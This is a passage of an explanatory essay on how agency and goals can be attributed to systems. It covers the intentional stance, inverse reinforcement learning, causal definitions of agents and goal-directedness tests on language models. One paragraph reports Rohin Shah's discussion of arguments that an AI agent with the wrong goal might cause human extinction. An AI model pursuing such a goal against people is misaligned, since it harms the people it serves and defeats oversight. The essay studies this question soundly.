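If an observer can find a goal for every system, then finding one for a particular system doesn't show that it is an agent. Abel and colleagues give the example of a rock, which one could describe as having the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. A constant utility function, which assigns every outcome the same value, fits any behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues note that every variable in their causal models counts as an agent with such a function. They add that treating a variable as this kind of agent leads to no false predictions, but to no informative ones either.

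A definition based on prediction can reject a constant goal for that reason, but a made-up goal that predicts exactly what the system does is harder to reject.

### Attributing an environment and a goal

McGregor and colleagues describe a system purely by its outward behaviour, as a "transducer". A transducer gives an output, possibly at random, then takes an input and turns into another transducer, which may behave differently. For example, the earlier vending machine is one transducer when it is empty and another when a coin is waiting, matching its two causal states. A possible agent's transducer is its policy.

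The observer then imagines an environment for the policy to act in. This environment is also a transducer, which takes the system's outputs as its inputs and sends back what the system senses. At each step it also gives or withholds a success signal that the system cannot see. An environment with such a signal is called a teleo-environment, and it represents both a belief and a goal. The observer supposes that the system believes the world works like this environment and wants success to occur at least once. The belief can be false, so the imagined environment need not resemble the system's real surroundings.

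Let S(π, ε) be the probability that policy π achieves success at least once in environment ε. The policy is optimal for ε if

S(π′, ε) ≤ S(π, ε) for every policy π′.

When this holds, an observer can consistently treat the system as a perfectly rational agent with that belief and that goal.

Every policy passes this test for some environment. If success never occurs whatever the system does, all policies are equally good, as with a constant utility function. McGregor and colleagues therefore also ask when a policy is the only optimal one. This is a much stronger requirement, because the belief and the goal then completely determine the behaviour, and a forecaster could predict it from them alone.

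### Why every deterministic machine qualifies

They prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that none of its outputs are random.

One half of the proof shows that a policy with any randomness cannot be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of two other policies. For instance, a machine that tosses a fair coin to choose its first output behaves half the time like a machine that always starts with 0, and half the time like one that always starts with 1. Its probability of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them is at least as likely to succeed.

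For the other half, McGregor and colleagues take any deterministic policy and build an environment to suit it. The environment sends random inputs. At each step, success occurs with probability 3/4 if the system has so far done exactly what the policy would do. Once the system departs from the policy, success never occurs. The policy never departs from itself, so it is certain to succeed eventually. Any other policy has some chance of departing before it succeeds, so its probability of success is less than one.

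Suppose a machine has two possible outputs, 0 and 1, and always gives 0. It succeeds with probability 1 in the environment built for it. In the same environment, a machine that always gives 1 can succeed only at the first step, before its different output takes effect, so it succeeds with probability 3/4. If a machine tosses a fair coin to choose each output, its probability of success s satisfies s = 3/4 + (1/4)(1/2)s, which gives 6/7. Even a machine that gives 0 at every step except the tenth fails with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million.

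The attributed belief is that the machine must behave exactly as it does or have no chance of success. This resembles the belief and desire that Dennett made up for his lectern. A motionless stone and a thermostat qualify in the same way, but a heater controlled by coin tosses does not, so the test depends on determinism, which does not separate agents from everything else.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* presents the theorem as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues' attempt to detect agents from their behaviour. The paper also acknowledges that its framework cannot rank one attribution above another, and suggests that the made-up belief will rarely help to explain a real agent.

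Requiring attributed beliefs to change sensibly as the system receives new information does not exclude made-up ones. McGregor and colleagues prove that an optimal policy always remains optimal if the observer updates the attributed beliefs by a version of Bayes' rule. The observer has to update as though success has not yet occurred, even when it may have.

Suppose the environment requires 0s until the first success and 1s afterwards. The machine that always gives 0 is still optimal, because only the first success counts. After one step, ordinary updating gives a probability of 3/4 that success has already occurred and that the environment now requires 1s. From then on, a machine that always gives 1 would have a 15/16 chance of a further success, against 13/16 for the machine that always gives 0. But the machine's outputs matter only if it has not yet succeeded, and in that case 0 is the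 right output. So requiring beliefs to be consistent over time does not exclude any deterministic policy.

### Penalising complicated goals

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out a system's rewards from its behaviour, met a similar problem much earlier. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that many reward functions make the same observed policy optimal, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. They proposed choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones, which excludes the zero reward. They also added a penalty that favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

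If rewards can depend on actions, the first of these rules does not exclude a reward function that gives one point for doing whatever the system actually does, because that function separates the observed policy very clearly from all others. The penalty does count against it, because the function gives a point in every state.

A more general penalty is the length of the shortest program that specifies the goal. A made-up goal must include the whole policy, so it is about as long as a description of the mechanism. In the earlier chess example, the aim of winning took 1,000 bits to specify and the chess program's code took a million. A goal of making exactly the moves that the code produces would take slightly more than a million bits, so the penalty strongly favours the aim of winning.

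The penalty also reflects a difference in predictive value. McGregor and colleagues assume that the observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, whereas a forecaster has only a record of its past behaviour. Suppose a machine has given 20 outputs with no obvious pattern. Two made-up goals of about equal length can both fit those outputs, but one may require a 0 next and the other a 1, so neither helps predict the next output. The aim of winning at chess, by contrast, helps predict moves in positions that have not yet come up.

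Watching the same system in different situations also reduces the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that, for systems whose choices are partly random, an observer only needs to see the system act on the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, which specify how much less it values later rewards. But the observer has to know how the system turns rewards into actions, including how random its choices are.

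### Separating goals from irrationality

Without that knowledge, the ambiguity is much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a policy into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns rewards into actions, with all its biases and limitations. Any reward is compatible with any policy if the planner is suitable. For instance, one can explain a mouse that always runs to the cheese in at least four ways:

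- It likes cheese and is good at getting what it likes.
- It hates cheese and always does what is worst for itself.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces these movements whatever the reward.
- It gets a reward for each movement that it in fact makes, and always takes the largest immediate reward.

All four explanations predict the same movements in every possible situation, so no experiment on the mouse's behaviour can decide between them.

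Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program. Running a planner on a reward gives the policy, and building the third or fourth explanation from the policy takes only a few more instructions. So in any reasonable programming language, these explanations are at most slightly longer than the shortest one. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a few instructions, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first.

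Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify exactly how people are irrational. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to include how much of each price was due to bias. Their claim about length is a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation. They prove only that simplicity will not pick out the sensible explanation. For a mouse, the sensible explanation may still be among the simplest.

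The second explanation is not a serious problem for a definition of agency, because a mouse that runs to food it hates still has a goal. The third is a bigger problem, because a planner that ignores the reward amounts to a description of a mechanism, and that description is never much longer than one with a real goal. If length is the only criterion, a goal can have only a limited advantage over a mechanism.

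Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must judge each other's preferences using shared assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as nearly rational. Orseau and colleagues also make such an assumption, which is that agents always take one of the best actions, apart from random errors. This excludes the second and third explanations, but it doesn't exclude a reward for doing whatever the system does.

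### The interpreter bound and computing time

Orseau and colleagues point out a similar limit on their own comparison of agents with devices. As noted earlier, a device description can include a program that plans for any goal, which they call an interpreter. If the interpreter is k bits long, one can rewrite an agent description with a goal of ℓ bits as a device description of ℓ + k bits that makes the same predictions. Since a description's weight halves with each extra bit of length, it follows that

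M_d ≥ 2^−k · M_g,

where M_d and M_g are the device and agent mixtures, as before. The odds in favour of an agent can therefore never exceed 2^k to 1, however long the record is. (This did not affect the grid-world experiment, where the devices were too simple to plan.)

How much the bound matters depends on k. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, the odds can go far higher than anyone would need. But in a programming language with a built-in instruction for planning, k might be only 10 bits, and the odds could never exceed about 1,000 to 1. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, the lengths of programs in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. The observer's choice of language can therefore decide a close case.

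A similar limit applies to how far a deterministic device description can beat an agent description. One can rewrite any deterministic device as an agent whose goal is to do what the device does, which adds a fixed c bits to the description. In Orseau and colleagues' model, the observer has to allow for errors, so a goal that the system pursues perfectly for T steps gives the record a probability of 1/(T + 1). The device description can therefore beat the agent description by a factor of at most about 2^c · (T + 1), which grows slowly as the record gets longer.

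Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting computing time as well as length does not remove their degenerate explanations, although it does penalise interpreters that plan ahead, which can be very slow. A planner that ignores the reward takes no longer than the policy itself. A planner that looks for the largest immediate reward would have to run the policy once for each possible action, or 30 times in a chess position with 30 legal moves, but a short extra instruction can make it recognise this kind of reward and run the policy only once.

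Limiting the complexity of the reward alone or the planner alone does not help either, because each degenerate explanation has a trivial reward or a trivial planner. Requiring the two to be equally complex excludes these cases, but one could then explain behaviour in half of all situations by a planner that ignores the reward, and behaviour in the other half by a made-up reward.

Orseau and colleagues get a different result because they penalise computing time only for the device. Their double penalty on the length of goals offsets this. It also helps to exclude made-up goals, because these contain the whole policy, whose length is then counted twice. A device that takes ℓ bits and runs for t steps has a penalty of about ℓ + log₂ t bits. The goal of doing what that device does has a penalty of 2(ℓ + c) bits, which is larger unless t is greater than 2^(ℓ + 2c). For a device of even 300 bits,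 that is more steps than any real machine could run. The goal of winning at chess has a penalty of 2,000 bits after doubling, far less than the million bits of code.

The drawback of the double penalty is that real goals can be complicated too. A person wants many things, so a full list of them might be more than half as long as a description of the mechanism that pursues them. The penalty could then make that person look more like a device than a chess program does.

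### Agents with limited memory

McGregor and colleagues suspect the answer may lie in bounded rationality, where a system needs to do only as well as its limitations allow. They model this by comparing a policy only with others in a restricted class, such as policies with limited memory. If the class includes every deterministic policy, the theorem still holds. But in narrower classes, a random policy can be uniquely optimal.

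Their example is a version of the absent-minded driver, a well-known problem in decision theory. A driver on a motorway with endless identical exits wants to leave at the second one, but she has no memory, so she cannot tell whether she has already passed any. She can only choose a probability p of turning off at each exit. She succeeds if she continues once and then turns, which has probability (1 − p)p. This probability is highest, at 1/4, when p = 1/2. If she always turned or always continued, she would never succeed. Among drivers without memory, tossing a fair coin at every exit is therefore the only optimal policy.

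This result is welcome in one way, since random behaviour can be a sensible response to forgetfulness, but it also lets in more non-agents. A forgetful driver who wants the third exit should turn at each exit with probability 1/3. More generally, if success requires a particular sequence of two kinds of output, with a of one kind and b of the other, the best memoryless policy gives the first kind with probability a/(a + b). Any such fraction is therefore uniquely optimal for some goal. The heater controlled by a fair coin was not uniquely optimal among all policies, but it is uniquely optimal among memoryless ones for the goal of being on and then off.

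The beliefs attributed to the driver also fail to update consistently. Once she has passed the first exit, the updated belief is that turning at the next exit will certainly succeed. The best memoryless policy is then always to turn, but she still tosses a coin, so her policy is no longer optimal.

McGregor and colleagues show that consistent updating is always possible if the class is closed under splicing. This means that a system can switch partway through to the behaviour of any other member of the class that could have reached the same point. The absent-minded driver cannot do this, because she has no memory and would need to remember that it was time to switch. Requiring consistency would exclude the coin-tossing heater, but it would also exclude the driver, who is a person with an ordinary goal.

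A restricted class would be more useful if it reflected what the system can do. An observer who knows that a machine has a single bit of memory has a good reason to compare it only with other one-bit machines. But an observer would find it hard to tell how much memory a machine has from behaviour alone, because a machine that never uses its memory looks the same from outside as one that has none.

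### Reading beliefs from inner states

An observer can penalise length and computing time using only the system's behaviour, once she has chosen a programming language and the size of the penalty. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, instead require her to know the system's inner states and how they change. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the system receives only indirect evidence about a hidden state of the world. An interpretation assigns a belief about the hidden state to each of the system's inner states. When an input changes the inner state, the new state's belief must be the one Bayes' rule gives for the old belief and that input. The system's output must also be the best action for its current belief.

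Biehl and Virgo build an example from a problem that Sondik solved in 1978. The machine stores a number between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. Suppose the number is 0, so the machine is "certain" that the hidden state is 2. It gives output 1, after which, according to the attributed model, the next hidden state is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The machine then receives an input that has probability 1/5 in hidden state 1 and 3/5 in hidden state 2. Bayes' rule gives

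(½ × 1/5) / (½ × 1/5 + ½ × 3/5) = 1/4,

and the machine's own rule does change the stored number from 0 to 0.25. The machine gives output 1 when the number is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise, which is the optimal policy for Sondik's problem.

The hidden states and rewards exist only in the interpretation, and the attributed model can be wrong about the machine's real surroundings. But the observer can no longer attribute just any belief at each moment, because the machine's inner states have to change as the belief would. This rules out many otherwise plausible interpretations. For example, a thermostat with no memory cannot have a belief about the weather that becomes more certain as evidence accumulates, because it has no inner states to represent the difference.

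Made-up goals can also pass this test. For any machine whose inner states and outputs follow fixed rules, we can suppose that the hidden state is an exact copy of the machine's own state. Each inner state then represents certainty about the hidden state, and every input changes that belief exactly as Bayes' rule requires. If the machine gets one point whenever it gives the output its rules specify for that state, it always acts optimally. So every deterministic machine has at least one consistent interpretation, much as every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some environment. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* notes that even an earlier version of the method, which covered beliefs but not goals, imposed relatively weak conditions and allowed more than one interpretation.

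The test is more useful when the observer already has a short goal that predicts the behaviour well and wants to know whether the inner states fit it. Even then, it may be too strict, because it requires exact Bayesian updating, which real animals presumably only approximate. Biehl and Virgo leave approximate updating out of their definition.

An agent's inner workings can also help to decide between goals that fit the same action. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. If her decision procedure estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when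 they are above one half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are below one half, she seems to want Bob to win.

This works only if the part of the procedure labelled as an estimate of her chances is one. Labels in a program can be misleading, and a brain has no labels. Rajcic and Søgaard likewise find that tests of inner states, like behavioural tests, have trouble separating goal-directed systems from others, and they conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. The results above support a weaker conclusion. An observer can measure how well a goal fits a system's behaviour or its inner states, but she first has to restrict which goals she will consider, and she cannot work out that restriction from the behaviour or the inner states alone.

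## Checking the description when conditions change

An observer can predict a thermostat by its rule (on below 19 °C, off above it) or by the goal of keeping the room near 19 °C. In a normal winter, both descriptions give the same predictions. Suppose an electrician rewires the heater so that it cools the room. When the temperature falls to 18 °C, the thermostat turns the device on, the room gets colder, and the device stays on. A system that aimed to keep the room near 19 °C would reverse its rule and keep the device off while the room was cold.

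The goal predicted the switch's behavior well before the rewiring and badly afterwards. Watching for longer before the rewiring would not have distinguished the two descriptions, because both gave the same probability to anything that could happen in a normal winter. To tell them apart, someone has to change the conditions or know enough about the inside of the thermostat to work out what a change would do.

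### Systems that would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues use this difference to define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

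They use the rock to criticise Orseau and colleagues' comparison of goals with mechanisms, which considers only what a system actually does and so might classify it as an agent when its behaviour fits a goal only by chance. They also argue that a system with a single yes-or-no decision has so few possible behaviours that no goal could describe them more briefly than a list.

To make their definition testable, Kenton and colleagues extend the usual causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second. They pair every variable with a mechanism variable, which specifies how the original variable depends on those that feed into it. For the thermostat's switch, the mechanism is the rule "on below 19 °C". For the room's temperature, it includes whether the device heats or cools. Rewiring the device changes the temperature's mechanism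 but not the switch's rule. If the switch belonged to an agent, there would be an arrow from the temperature's mechanism to the switch's, since changing the consequences of an action could change the rule that selects it.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

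- Choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.
- Choosing left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30.

A mouse that wants cheese and knows these probabilities will choose to go right. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about each change. If the cheese is usually on the left, the two chances swap and the mouse switches to left. If the cheese stays on the right but the mouse slips three times out of four, it should also switch to left, because that is now the best way to end up on the right. The experimenter therefore draws arrows from the mechanisms for the cheese and the ice to the mouse's rule.

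To find out which of these the mouse cares about for its own sake, the experimenter next gives out cheese with the same probability wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Finally, the experimenter gives out cheese as usual again but carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. If the mouse stops responding to where the cheese is, it must have been responding because of what its choice could bring about. The procedure therefore labels the mouse's choice as a decision and the cheese as its goal.

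The mouse has to be able to find out about each change. If the experimenter moves the cheese once, without any sign, the mouse will go the wrong way, but we learn little from this about whether it is an agent. The result also depends on treating each trial as a fresh start. Someone who described the mouse by its whole history could say that it follows one unchanging rule for learning, just as Menace follows one for drawing beads.

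Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure draws the correct diagram under five assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change. Another is that only agents' decisions adapt for the sake of their effects, which is close to what a definition of agency is supposed to establish. So the theorem shows that the procedure can find the agents in a model where nothing else behaves like one, but not that everything it finds in the real world is an agent. The procedure also mistakenly counts two agents as one when they have exactly the same goal, as when a robot helps a person get what she wants.

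The choice of variables matters too. Suppose the variables are a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct. If someone changed the temperature scale, the designer would draw a different blueprint, so the procedure labels the blueprint as a decision and correct readings as the goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer itself becomes the decision, because a different scale would have led to a different thermometer. If the modeller instead leaves out the readings, the thermometer becomes the goal. All three diagrams are reasonable, but a reader of the second might think the thermometer is deciding something. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the variables are part of the frame.

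### Whether the designers belong to the system

A finished thermostat does not redesign itself, so it is not an agent on this definition. However, its designers would have built it differently if they had known that it cooled the room. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They take the same view of most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The policy is frozen once training stops, so it will not respond to a change in what its actions do, but training in the changed world would have produced a different policy. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy. AlphaGo's network, which easily qualified as an agent under Orseau and colleagues' method, would presumably fail this test.

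Including the designers in the system helps with some predictions. Someone who wants to know what thermostats will do in ten years, when heating systems may work quite differently, can safely assume that they will keep rooms comfortable. But this doesn't help predict what the thermostat already on the wall will do. Including the designers would also make almost any tool part of an agent, since a hammer's designers would have shaped it differently if nails were different. The designers would be agents without the hammer, so adding it to the system explains nothing about agency.

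Setting the creation process aside is harder when there is no designer. If an experimenter replaces a bacterium's sugar with a poison that its receptors cannot distinguish from sugar, the bacterium will swim towards the poison, like the thermostat that keeps cooling a cold room. Over many generations, natural selection might produce bacteria that avoid the poison, so the population can adapt even if no single bacterium does. On this definition, the population would be a better candidate for agency than the bacterium, which Barandiaran and colleagues considered one of the clearest cases of agency.

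The line between informing a system and redesigning it is also unclear. Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents partly because one can tell a person that the consequences of her actions have changed. Suppose a chess program looks up the legal moves in a file, and someone changes how knights move and updates the file. The program will immediately play differently, and probably well. It has adapted to new information if the file is one of its inputs, but has been redesigned if the file is part of the program. A language model is an easier case, because a user can tell it that two controls have been swapped. If it then uses them correctly, it has adapted much as a person would, even though its training has finished.

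### Intervening and summarising

The thermostat illustrates a general problem with summaries. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives a medical example. Researchers once thought that total blood cholesterol affected the risk of heart disease, but some experiments found that raising it increased the risk and others found the opposite. The total combines LDL cholesterol, which increases the risk, and HDL cholesterol, which reduces it, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind a diet raises.

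Such a summary can be sufficient for prediction and still fail when conditions change. Suppose, using made-up figures, that each unit of LDL adds one point of risk, each unit of HDL removes one, and everybody has three times as much LDL as HDL. If one person's total is four units higher than another's, she has three more units of LDL and one more of HDL, so her risk is two points higher. The total predicts risk perfectly, so measuring LDL and HDL separately would add nothing. But if a doctor prescribes a diet that adds four units of HDL alone, the total predicts that the risk will rise by two points, when it actually falls by four.

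Causal abstraction is a stricter standard that rules out summaries like this one. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, explain the basic condition as a comparison of two routes from the detailed model to the coarse one. Someone can intervene in the detailed model, see what happens and then summarise the result. Or she can summarise first, translate the intervention into the terms of the coarse model and make it there. Both routes must lead to the same probabilities:

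τ(P_fine after i) = P_coarse after ω(i), for every allowed intervention i.

Here τ summarises detailed states, and ω translates detailed interventions into coarse ones. In one of their examples, 99 voters belong to three groups of 33, and the members of each group respond to two advertisements with the same probabilities. A coarse model that keeps only each group's vote count and the winner satisfies the condition if the only allowed interventions are running or withdrawing the advertisements. If someone can also force the third voter to vote yes, the coarse model has no clear corresponding intervention.

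The goal description of the thermostat fails this condition when the heater is rewired as a cooler. If an engineer makes that change in a detailed model of the circuits, runs the model and summarises the result, she finds a switch that stays on in a room that keeps getting colder. If she first summarises the thermostat as a system whose goal is to keep the room at 19 °C and then makes the change, she predicts a switch that stays off when the room is cold. The results differ, so the goal is not a causal abstraction of the thermostat if rewiring is an allowed intervention. It may still be one if the only allowed interventions are opening a window or changing the weather.

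How strict the condition is therefore depends on which interventions are listed. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives an example of a coarse model that passes despite missing a causal link, and notes that allowing fewer interventions weakens the connection between the two models. Beckers and Halpern also think Rubenstein and colleagues' original definition is too permissive. It lets the modeller choose how to translate interventions, and a convenient choice of probabilities for the background conditions can hide real differences between models. In Beckers and Halpern's stricter version, the summary of states determines how interventions translate, and the two routes must agree whatever the background conditions are. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) adopts a stricter definition for similar reasons.

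A coarse variable in such a model does not have to correspond to its own group of detailed variables. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions, which account for all potential interventions, that lack this correspondence. So a goal could in principle pass a demanding causal test even if no particular part of the system stored it. This matters for defining agency without requiring an internal intention.

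Causal states do not always meet this standard, because they may fail to predict the effects of interventions if the observer cannot see the whole system. In that case, Rosas and colleagues treat them only as an informed guess about causes. In the cholesterol example, someone who records only the total and the risk would find a simple and reliable pattern, but the new diet would break it. Causal closure has the same limitation, despite its name, because it compares summaries based on observed probabilities.

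### Predictions about new situations

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has used a similar point to object to defining agency by the intentional stance. He accepts the stance as an account of what people mean by "agent", but denies that it can support arguments about the dangers of AI. People who make these arguments usually predict that an AI system will do something it has never done before, such as causing human extinction, because it is an agent with the wrong goal. If "agent" means only that the intentional stance reliably predicts the system's behaviour, the evidence for calling it an agent comes from situations in which humans did not go extinct. Shah asks why the stance should remain reliable when it predicts extinction. He thinks the answer has to come from elsewhere, such as how the system works inside, trends in the behaviour of such systems or the kinds of program that training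 tends to produce.

The earlier suggestion that the stance should also have to work in situations nobody has observed was a reply to Shah. A description that generalises this way should match the real causes of the system's behaviour as closely as possible. In that reply, the further assumptions this requires are reasons to expect the description to generalise, and the stance remains the meaning of "agent".

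Accepting the reply preserves the definition, but it also means granting most of what Shah wanted. If agency includes success in new situations, nobody can call a system an agent based on its record alone, and predicting that success depends on the extra assumptions.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can infer from a record of a system's behaviour under favourable assumptions. They assume that the observer knows what the system is trying to maximise. They also assume that the system knows exactly what each of its actions does in the environment where it is observed, and always chooses the action it expects to be best. Even then, the system's behaviour in other environments can depend on beliefs that the observer cannot identify.

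Their example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the observed environment, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the system prefers B. It then treats patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two causal models make the same predictions about the original data, including how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure, but different predictions about these new patients. In one model, A works for 20% of them and B for 80%. In the other, A works for 80% and B for 40%. The system will choose B if it believes the first model and A if it believes the second, and we can't tell from its past choices which it believes.

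Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice in conditions like these. In the example, the system could expect B's success rate to be anywhere from 40 percentage points lower than A's to 80 points higher, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Ruling out a choice tends to be easier if the new condition was already common in the original data, and observing the system in more environments narrows the range. If the system learns only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, the observer can't rule out any choice.

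The range also widens if the system's real goal differs from the one the observer measures. Suppose that a patient who is healthy by the observer's measure has at least a 90% probability of being healthy by the system's measure. Then B is guaranteed to be at most 64 points worse than A, instead of at most 40. If there is no known connection between the two measures, there is no guarantee.

These results favour Shah's position over the hope that a goal and a long record will be enough to predict a system's choices. The missing information can be specific, for in the example, an observer who learned what the system believes about blood pressure could predict its choice without knowing anything else about its mechanism.

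### Tests on trained systems

Experimenters can also change the conditions for a trained system and see whether its goal still predicts what it does. Everitt and colleagues did this in one of their block tasks, where a language model had to plan and then build two towers of nearly equal height. Each action had a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each update on the state of the blocks had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. A fixed list of moves would soon go wrong, while a system aiming for equal towers would notice a misplaced block and move it.

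Each model did the task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. No model did it perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to the results expected from their scores on the separate steps. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on this measure in all four main tasks. Except for the Gemini models, this order also mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This is some evidence that the measure can predict behaviour outside the situation where it was measured. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

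In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and went ahead without doing so. Its towers were less equal than they could have been. Everitt and colleagues tested only the goal in the instructions, and they suggest that training may have given models other goals, such as keeping their answers short. An observer could explain the missing measurements by adding such a goal to the description, but would then have to check that the goal also predicts the model's behavior in other tasks.

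Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on 300 grids, with ten attempts at each, and found that rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to the model's performance. Swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference either. A model that had only learned to head in a certain direction would have done much worse after the swap.

Neither experiment is quite the same as rewiring the heater, because GPT-OSS-20B could see each new grid in full, and the random actions in the block task followed no pattern that a model could learn to correct. A closer test would make the command "left" move the model to the right, without telling the model, and check whether it starts to compensate.

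The model's tendency to pick up keys is harder to predict from its goal. In a further test, Arghal and colleagues built mazes with two equally short routes to the goal and put a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, though the key should have made no difference if only the goal mattered. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in the same mazes without a key. Rotating and reflecting ordinary grids would not have revealed this tendency, because those grids had no keys.

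## Checking what intentions explain that prediction leaves out

Suppose a forecaster can use a short goal to predict a system well, even when conditions change. Someone who defines agency by intentions can still object that the forecaster has missed what makes the system an agent. Several well-known examples seem to support this objection, but they don't all concern the same question.

Imagine a two-year-old who knocks over a vase while reaching for a biscuit. She is an agent, since she was trying to get the biscuit, but she didn't knock over the vase intentionally. Few people would hold her responsible for either act as they would an adult. There are therefore three separate questions: what makes something an agent, what makes an action intentional, and what makes an agent responsible. An example that matters for one may not matter for the others.

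### The climber who lets go

In an essay from 1973, Davidson imagines a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. They caused the movement that would satisfy the desire, but he never chose to let go and did not do so intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

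In other deviant cases, the chain goes wrong after the person has acted. In an example Davidson borrows from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. David Armstrong suggested that, for the killing to be intentional, the death must happen roughly as the killer reasoned it would. Davidson was unsure whether this condition solves the pig case, but was sure it doesn't solve the case of the climber, whose chain goes wrong before his hand moves. We could also require that the climber want to loosen his hold, but that want might unnerve him too. Davidson despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action.

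Someone who sees only the fall can't distinguish this climber from a murderer, but the two would behave differently if conditions changed. Suppose the rope runs through a clamp that opens only when someone squeezes it hard. The murderer will squeeze it, while the unnerved climber's hand will go slack and his companion will be safe. If the rope snags on a rock, the murderer will free it, while the unnerved climber may well grab it in relief. The murderer adapts his movements to whatever will drop the other man, and Kenton and colleagues identify a decision by roughly this kind of adaptation.

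This reply works for most cases, but some are harder. Suppose the climber has decided to drop his companion on the count of three, and his nerves loosen his grip at two. If he had needed to squeeze a clamp to drop his companion, he would have done so a second later, so predictions about what he would do in other conditions match those for the murderer. To classify the fall correctly, a forecaster has to know enough about what was happening inside him to tell whether the process that moved his hand at two would have adapted to those conditions. A goal and a record of behaviour are therefore not enough to define intentional action. The causal theory has the same gap, since it requires intentions to cause actions "in the right way" but cannot specify what that way is.

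The example challenges an account of which events are the climber's actions. It is a much weaker objection to a definition of an agent, because the climber has goals and pursues them whether or not he lets go on purpose.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes a machine that can hold a conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible typed conversation of that length in which one person always responds sensibly. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. It will respond sensibly to anything the judge says, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

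Block writes about intelligence, by which he means the possession of thought or reason, but a similar machine is a problem for definitions of agency. Suppose a machine plays chess by looking up its moves in a table that lists a strong move for every position. The goal of winning describes the machine's play far more briefly than the table does, so Orseau and colleagues' method would almost certainly classify the machine as an agent.

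One objection is that no such machine could exist. Block considers an estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word English sentences, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He adds that matter may be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so the table could fit inside a head there.

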